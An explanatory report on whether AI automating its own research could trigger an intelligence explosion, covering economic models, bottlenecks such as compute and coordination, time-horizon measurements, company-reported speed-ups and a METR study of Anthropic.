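Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. The tasks depend on one another, so even a large surplus of work on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

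If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, if AI can do half the tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold. If AI can do nine-tenths, the limit is about 370-fold.

Improving AI's capability without adding compute also has a limited effect, because an AI system that learns new tasks has less computing power to spend on each. If the available AI labour is equivalent to three times the human staff, total research output cannot exceed four times what the humans produce alone, however many tasks AI learns.

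An explosion in this model therefore has two conditions where the simpler model had one:

- Efficiency: *λη*/*β* > 1
- Capability: *λμ*/((1 − *σ*)*β*) > 1

When *A* rises by 1%, efficiency rises by *η*% (eta) and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by *μ*% (mu). *σ* (sigma) measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. If *η* is 1, the efficiency condition is the familiar requirement that *r* exceed 1. The capability condition is new. The slower of the two kinds of improvement sets the long-run pace.

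Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency, the amount of work AI does with the same compute, has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, just above the threshold. To estimate capability, Tadepalli used the evaluation organisation METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and software accounts for a little under half of that growth. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work left to people. This gives a capability figure of 3.45, well above the threshold.

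Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, because the efficiency figure was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws.

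Better data on efficiency would therefore help most. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli also suggests that a government wanting to prevent an explosion should try to slow efficiency gains before capability gains. At the central estimate, cutting the efficiency figure by about 6% would be enough to prevent one.

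The model assumes that people always keep some of the research tasks, so it doesn't cover full automation, which is where the other calculations begin. An AI system that chose research directions better than any human would count in the model only as a more efficient worker on that task. If AI took over every task, the capability condition would no longer apply, and the outcome would depend on efficiency, for which the central estimate is barely above 1.

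## What could slow or stop the feedback loop

When the returns to AI research are this close to the threshold, a modest obstacle could determine whether progress speeds up. Economists and AI researchers have pointed to several. Some would only slow an intelligence explosion, while others would end it early or prevent it.

### Ideas get harder to find

The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), covering an earlier version of the paper, puts the decline in each researcher's productivity at 6.8% a year, enough to halve it every ten years. Bloom and colleagues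 found falling productivity in every area they examined, but growth continued because research effort rose fast enough to offset it.

These figures imply high returns to research, even though they seem to rule out an intelligence explosion. In forty years, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort produced nearly five doublings of density. But denser chips did not produce more chip designers. If they had, each doubling of density would have doubled the number of designers, and only about 16% more were needed to keep up the pace.

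Research effort here includes spending on equipment, as it does in Forethought's similar figure for computing hardware, so the returns to extra labour alone would be lower. But Chan and colleagues estimate that even at today's pace, efficiency gains would expand a fully automated research workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

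Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if *r* is below 1 when AI takes over the research. If *r* starts above 1, they end the explosion later, because software cannot become more efficient than physics and mathematics allow.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers usually have to test an idea for a better training method by training a model, and adding researchers does not add the chips this requires. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about what would happen if a company had 900 times as much research labour. The main conclusion was that a shortage of compute for experiments would probably hold the company back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies also need compute to run the AI researchers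 and to train the finished model, and that a shortage for either purpose could weaken the loop. Tadepalli's model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

More thought can replace some experiments, because a careful researcher discards bad ideas before testing them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this goes. They use *σ* for the ease with which labour replaces compute in research. If AI does all the research and the amount of compute is fixed, the condition for an explosion depends on *σ*:

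- **Above 1:** labour can replace compute without limit, and an explosion requires only that *r* exceed 1.
- **Exactly 1:** only labour's share of the research counts. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, *r* has to exceed 3.
- **Below 1:** compute sets a ceiling on research, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

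The estimates of *σ* are based on 27 yearly observations of headcount, wages, and the price and amount of compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measure how much more compute each employee had as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Two ways of doing the calculation gave opposite answers, 2.58 and −0.10.

Suppose, for example, that wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, and a company gives each researcher six times as much compute. *σ* comes out at about 2.58, which suggests that the company can easily replace labour with compute. But suppose that its largest models also take six times as much compute to train. A test at nearly full size now costs three times as much as before, and each researcher can still run the same number. The company has paid triple rather than run fewer tests, which suggests that researchers cannot do without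 them. Whitfill and Wu got the estimate of −0.10 by counting near-full-size tests instead of raw compute. The theory does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thought achieves nothing without extra tests.

The evidence for the pessimistic answer is weak. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI, that it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of near-full-size tests never changed, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The optimistic answer is fragile too. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate behind it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold.

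Tests on small models might get around the shortage of computing power. If a model a thousandth of the full size could predict the full-size result, a company could run a thousand times as many tests. But a one-off gain only raises the limit on progress. To remove the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting such results from small tests. More efficient software does not help by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for tests and for full-size models in the same proportion.

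Small tests also miss some of the most valuable ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations, and used other researchers' estimates for some innovations they could not test. At that scale, the total gain in efficiency was less than a hundredfold.

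Much of the difference comes from innovations that help large models more than small ones. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM, an older design, to reach a modest level of performance, and about a 29th as much to reach a more demanding level. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives early transformers a 352-fold advantage. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

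These figures suggest how much lower *r* might be if compute stopped growing. A 22,000-fold gain is about 14 doublings and a hundredfold gain is fewer than 7, so an estimate based on the larger figure would fall by more than half if the smaller one were right. That comparison is too pessimistic for a company that already has a huge fixed stock of chips, because it would get the large-scale benefit of a new design as good as the transformer at once. Gundlach and colleagues also tested models of at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), tiny by current standards, and studied no innovations after 2023. Their finding is still a good reason to distrust any single figure for software progress, because the same series of models can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with standard transformers.

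Training data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers already have models generate their own attempts and learn from the successful ones. This method suits AI research because an agent can change a training program and measure whether it works better. In biology, finding the answer often requires laboratory work, so AI could advance much faster at programming than at medicine.

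### Tasks that AI cannot do

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work instant. The other 10 days' work takes as long as before, so the project goes only ten times as fast. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the general rule, which computer designers call Amdahl's law, to scientific research. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *S* times as fast, the whole speeds up by

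1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI does 90% of the work, making it a hundred times as fast instead of ten times does not double the overall speed. Once AI is a hundred times as fast, automating another 9% of the work increases the overall speed far more.

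Tadepalli's limit for the same 90% is about 370-fold rather than tenfold, because in that model extra work on automated tasks partly makes up for scarce human work. For example, running a thousand more simulations might spare a human expert some difficult judgements. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the strength of such bottlenecks, the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

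The share of work done by AI could rise above 90%. If AI took over half of the remaining human work every year, the maximum speed-up would double every year, from 10 times to 20 and then 40. Whether the remaining human tasks stop an explosion therefore depends on how fast automation advances.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model how progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Suppose that a 1% improvement in either software or chips leads to a further 0.7% improvement in the same field and 0.4% in the other. With software alone, the gains would shrink from 1% to 0.7%, then 0.49%, and so on. If both fields start with a 1% gain, each then gains 1.1%, then 1.21%, and the gains keep growing. Two fields can therefore sustain an explosion together even when neither could alone.

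Their model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that resist automation did not change this result as long as AI took them over fast enough.

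If AI also improves chips, the supply of compute can grow, which weakens the objection about experiments. But new chips and factories take months or years, so the objection still counts against a very fast explosion. It is also unclear whether automation will be fast enough. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would delay the rest.

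### Work that has to happen in order

Even if AI could do every task, a company might not be able to use all its AI researchers at once. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a team trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they can build on it.

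Charles Jones's equation assumes that researchers duplicate one another's work, but also that each doubling of their number speeds up progress by the same proportion, no matter how many there already are. Trammell thinks only a limited number of researchers can work together usefully at any given time, and that better tools for dividing and combining work can raise that limit. If a company had 20 million AI researchers and tools that could coordinate only 100,000, the other 19.9 million would add nothing until the tools improved.

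The outcome then depends on how fast those tools improve. If they keep up with the growth of the AI workforce, the usual condition on *r* still determines whether there is an explosion. If they fall behind the workforce but improve faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing it to keep rising indefinitely.

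AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, and lists other advantages that do not depend on how many AI systems there are, such as better judgement about which research to pursue. He also thinks a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to coordinate them. Nobody has measured whether that would remain true with millions of AI researchers, so his argument is best read as showing a gap in the case for an explosion.

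Training runs are the clearest example of work that takes time. Chan and colleagues say they can last three months or more, which is at least as long as the minimum in Ord's example. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, the pace of progress eventually stops rising unless each generation brings a larger gain than the last or the runs get shorter.

Doubling the efficiency of training halves the time needed to reach a given level of ability on the same chips, and developers can keep improving a model after its main training run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go.

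### Losses at each step

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, expects AI to become central to its own development without setting off an explosion. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Lambert sets three conditions for recursive self-improvement. Models must keep producing better models, each improvement must be larger than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it continues. Lambert thinks friction will undermine these conditions, and that "loss and repetition" will increase as companies add compute and agents.

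The condition on efficiency is stricter than an explosion requires. Suppose each improvement enables another 1.3 times as large. If friction wastes 10% of each gain, the ratio is still 1.17 and the improvements keep growing. If it wastes 30%, the ratio falls to 0.91 and they shrink. Losses that increase with the number of agents are more serious, because the ratio could start above 1 and drop below it as the workforce grows. But these are largely the coordination problems Trammell describes, so they should not count as a separate reason for doubt.

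Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. This prediction is hard to test unless he specifies what to measure. If models became three times as efficient to train every year, a chart of efficiency would curve sharply upwards, but the models' scores on a test might rise by the same number of points each year.

### Delay, limit or prevention

The table sorts the frictions by their likely effect on an explosion driven by software alone and lists records that AI companies have or could easily collect.

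| Friction | Likely effect | What company data could show |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Prevents an explosion if *r* starts below 1, and otherwise limits its size | How much efficiency has risen for each increase in staff, AI labour and compute |
| Compute for experiments | Prevents it if thought cannot replace tests, and otherwise slows it | Compute spent on research each year, and how well small tests predicted full-size results |
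| Tasks that AI cannot do | Limit the speed-up if the human share stops shrinking, and otherwise delay it | Which steps still wait for people, and how quickly that list is shrinking |
| Work that has to happen in order | Delays it, or prevents lasting acceleration if coordination stops improving fast enough | How much faster a project goes with ten or a hundred times as many agents |
| Long training runs | Delay it | Time between generations, and how much models improve between major runs |

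Physical limits on software progress can still leave room for a great deal of change. Forethought estimates that software alone could bring about four more advances as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 before reaching those limits, if ability keeps rising with efficiency as it has in recent years. Friction that prevents a software explosion may only delay a slower one that includes chips and factories.

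Of the frictions, company records would help most in assessing the shortage of compute for experiments, because the two published estimates differ on whether an explosion is possible and both rely on guesses about figures the companies know. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. They say current reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report.

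Trammell suggests a new experiment to test coordination limits. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. They could then see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

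## What measurements of AI progress show so far

AI companies now hand much of their research to AI, so people can start to check whether AI is speeding up its own improvement. If AI resembles earlier industrial technologies, its developers could automate most of their programming and still improve their models at about the old rate, because ideas get harder to find and other steps in the research limit its pace. If an intelligence explosion is starting, the rate of improvement should rise and keep rising as AI takes over more of the work.

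Fast progress alone fits either account. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two, but that is still exponential growth. In an explosion, the doubling time would keep shrinking because AI would be doing the research. A company can also shorten the doubling time for a while by buying more chips.

A year of data may be too little to distinguish a constant doubling time from a shrinking one. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 89% as long as the one before, a milder acceleration than Chan and colleagues calculated. After a year, the quantity has grown 15-fold, compared with tenfold if the doubling time had stayed constant, and measurement errors could easily hide that gap. After two years, it has grown about 2,600-fold instead of a hundredfold.

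### Time horizons

The most closely watched measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it times skilled professionals on self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has an AI system attempt each task six times. It fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to the time people needed, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, that was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

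METR (2026) estimated that AI time horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that they now double about every 3.6 months, which is about 1.8 times the earlier growth rate. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which METR needed because its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

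The shorter doubling time is so far consistent with both an explosion and a single switch from one exponential to a steeper one. METR found in March 2025 that an exponential fitted the data since 2019 much better than a hyperbola. That result is weak evidence about the feedback loop, since AI was doing hardly any AI research in those years.

Another possible explanation is that developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures, all mainly of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress did not speed up on another test, in which models could not use external tools, but that test had only about a year of data from before the new training methods.

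The horizons are much less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for errors in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short. A horizon of 27 hours might really be 12 hours, or 62. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the analysis could not check.

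A horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work without help. AI usually finishes these tasks several times faster than people do. METR's human testers start without background knowledge, as a new recruit would, so a two-hour horizon represents less than two hours of work for an employee who already knows the project. The tasks also have clear goals and are scored automatically, and METR has found that AI does much worse when people judge the whole result.

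Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such horizons with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, horizons on real work would be only about a year and a half behind the benchmark estimates, the time five doublings take at the current rate. But Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026, which would mean that ability on real work is growing more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

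AI ability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that a degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but nobody knows whether going from a one-hour horizon to a two-hour one is as large an improvement as going from ten hours to twenty. Progress can therefore speed up on one scale and stay steady on another, which weakens any claim based on a single score that progress is or isn't accelerating.

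### What the companies report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research. The table draws on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

| Company | Measurement | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Engineers added 8 times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024 | More code may include less valuable code |
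| Anthropic | In a poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI raised their output about fourfold | People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Anthropic | AI made a small training program 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026 | People set the goal and the scoring in advance |
| OpenAI | AI agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work | A day of agent work may achieve less than a human day |
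| OpenAI | Each active experimenter ran a record number of experiments | The company also had much more compute |

Both companies find that AI is better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. In one Anthropic project, agents looked for ways for a weak AI model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as the weak one, and 100% meant that it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

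Anthropic also tested its models' judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Each model saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step, and another model that knew how the session had ended compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's proposal 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals were judged better only about 20% of the time. A researcher could still use such a model for a second opinion if they could recognise when its proposal was worse than their own.

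By Anthropic's measurements of September 2026, the share of work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup is probably larger, because AI also speeds up work that people supervise more closely. At OpenAI, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

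### Why more code need not mean faster progress

OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these measures of activity do. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, gives one reason in an essay on Anthropic's eightfold rise in code, which is that coding is only part of a researcher's job and the rest may not get any faster. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and every project needs a fixed amount of code. If coding became instant, they could finish twice as many projects and would write twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore can't come from doing the same kind of work faster. Researchers must be writing code they would once have thought not worth writing, such as tools for exploring data, or longer code for the same purpose.

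The usefulness of the extra code is also limited by the shortage of compute that Cunningham and colleagues describe in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Code for an experiment contributes nothing until chips are free to run it, and a successful experiment improves the product only when the company trains a model that uses the result. If programming gets eight times faster while the supply of chips only doubles, untested ideas pile up. Anthropic describes a similar shortage of staff time. Its employees struggle to review code as fast as AI produces it, and they have far more new ideas than they can pursue.

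The same reasoning also works in reverse. If overall progress really has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more:

1. Overall progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
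2. Better software requires both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so researchers need to work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary figure might be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. This is close to the calculated result, but the calculation has enough adjustable assumptions that the match is only weak support. The third step matters more for the feedback loop. Even keeping progress at a constant doubled pace requires AI's contribution to keep growing, so progress can look steady while automation increases rapidly.

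### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct test so far measured the overall pace of progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data on models, staff and compute. Their main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold.

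This is good evidence that AI now speeds up research at one leading company, but the size of the effect is uncertain because other reasonable analyses of the index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) concedes that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace, could explain the data from public models alone. When Mythos appeared, Todd (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*) suggested that such a jump could be chance or could result from an unusually large training run, which a company can't repeat every few months. Anthropic's later internal models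 make the single-jump explanation less likely.

Outsiders can check only part of the evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Small differences in wording also hid how close Anthropic was to its own warning levels. For example, the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In a separate review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's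 July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

After doubling, the pace of progress could stay at twice the old rate, which would be a steeper exponential, or keep rising to four and then eight times that rate, as in an explosion. The outcome depends on whether the returns to research effort exceed the threshold for acceleration when compute is fixed, and Anthropic's compute was not fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the result as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. The result rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments stops extra labour from helping at all, but the shortage could still take effect later, when AI labour has grown further.

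Davidson adds that an intelligence explosion is not much less likely if AI contributed little to Anthropic's speed-up. In that case, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which would also make the feedback loop stronger. The exception would be a one-off gain, such as the first large-scale use of a new training method.

### Google DeepMind's steadier record

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

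However, in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. His remark is compatible with the steady index if AI's help is making up for ideas that are harder to find. AI would then be a major cause of each new model without raising the rate at which models improve. The index is better evidence about that rate than a remark in an interview, though it covers an earlier period.

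Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's results may differ because the companies use different indexes, or because one has automated more of its research than the other. Still, if heavy use of AI reliably doubled the pace of research, a company where AI writes most of the code should show some sign of it. Google DeepMind's result fits the ratchet account and is a reason not to treat Anthropic's figure as typical of the industry.

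### AI on an employee's work

Benchmarks can also hide weaknesses that matter in research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI reported giving six recent models tasks from its own work and grading the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

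The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also chose their own output over better human work. This matters for the feedback loop because a system that can't recognise better work is poorly suited to deciding which ideas the next model should use.

METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may close.

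These results are consistent with the speed-up at Anthropic, because an AI assistant that falls short of the standard for an employee can still save the employee a great deal of time. But they are evidence against the idea that a 27-hour time horizon means a company can leave AI to do a few days of research unsupervised.

### Mathematics

Progress in mathematics has been far more abrupt than any of these trends. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians resolved fewer than that in total from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a year.

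AI Impacts converts jumps into years of earlier progress, which gives a rough idea of this jump's size. At the average rate of those 34 years, 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years. Subtracting the half-year that passed leaves at least 33 years of progress, which the group would call a moderate jump. If mathematicians had solved four problems every year, their record for a single year, the same solutions would have taken eight years, and the jump would fall to seven and a half, below the group's ten-year minimum. The comparison is also loose because the solutions were separate results over six months, not a single step, and because one famous problem may be worth dozens of lesser ones.

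Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Chance discoveries of counterexamples therefore do not explain the wave of AI results. A single counterexample can disprove a general claim, so a machine that tries huge numbers of cases might do well at such problems and badly at the rest.

Explaining it does not require a feedback loop either. A problem is solved only when its proof is complete, so an AI system can improve for years without solving anything on the list. Mathematicians had also already solved the problems within their reach, leaving a backlog of slightly harder ones. Suppose that 30 of the problems need between one and three times the ability of the best human teams, and that AI's ability doubles every 3.6 months. At that steady exponential rate, AI would pass through the range in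 under six months, and the 30 solutions would arrive almost together.

AI's scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad fit this explanation. They rose from 2024 to 2025, while the number of famous problems AI had solved hardly changed. That number jumped when AI crossed a threshold, much as the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped when aircraft could fly the whole way.

Faster AI research may have helped models reach the threshold sooner. If a company made two years of progress in one year, its models could have reached it up to a year early. But mathematics would be part of the feedback loop only if the solutions helped build better AI, and most theorems don't help train language models.

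Only 68 problems remain on the list, too few for the count to show whether the pace is still rising. At 32 every six months, AI would solve them all in about 13 months. If they are much harder than those already solved, the count will slow even while AI keeps improving. A better test would use a large set of unsolved problems of graded difficulty and record how much further each new generation of models gets and how long each generation takes to arrive.

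## How fast AI changes society, and whether the change can be undone

During AI's six-month run of mathematical breakthroughs, output per hour in American businesses grew at an ordinary pace. A proof is finished as soon as someone has checked it, but a drug that AI designs must still go through trials in people, and then doctors have to learn when to prescribe it. An insurer that buys AI to handle claims saves little until it has reorganised its claims department and satisfied its regulator. AI can therefore become far more capable in a year when most people's lives hardly change.

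### From invention to everyday use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build a theory of AI around this delay. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so a normal technology can still have enormous effects. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that determines its own future. Like Farrell and Shalizi, who treat AI as a social technology, they expect institutions to shape the outcome. They predict that the economic transformation will take decades, because a technology passes through several stages and different obstacles slow each one. The table is based on Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

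| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Turning methods into products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps users | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
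| Adaptation | Products tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Success at one stage doesn't reliably predict success at the next. AI can pass the bar exam, for example, but lawyers' work isn't answering exam questions. Wide adoption doesn't necessarily mean heavy use, either. In the early figures Narayanan gives, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, output per hour across the economy rises by 0.125% to 0.875%.

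### How long factories took to electrify

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example of such a delay. In 1990 he published *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator) to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. The dates in the table come from Pethokoukis's account of David's work in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023), Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), and David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

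| Year | Stage of electrification in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1879 | Inventors develop a practical light bulb |
| 1883 | A factory probably uses electricity to drive machinery for the first time |
| 1900 | Electric motors supply less than 5% of factories' mechanical power |
| 1919 | They supply just over half |
| 1929 | They supply nearly 80% |

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the machines to the shafts. The whole network turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that meant moving materials back and forth between them.

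The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later, owners gave each group of machines a short shaft and its own motor. The large gains came when they put a separate motor on every machine. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order the work required, and alter one department without shutting down the rest. Some older plants kept their electrically driven line shafts until the 1960s.

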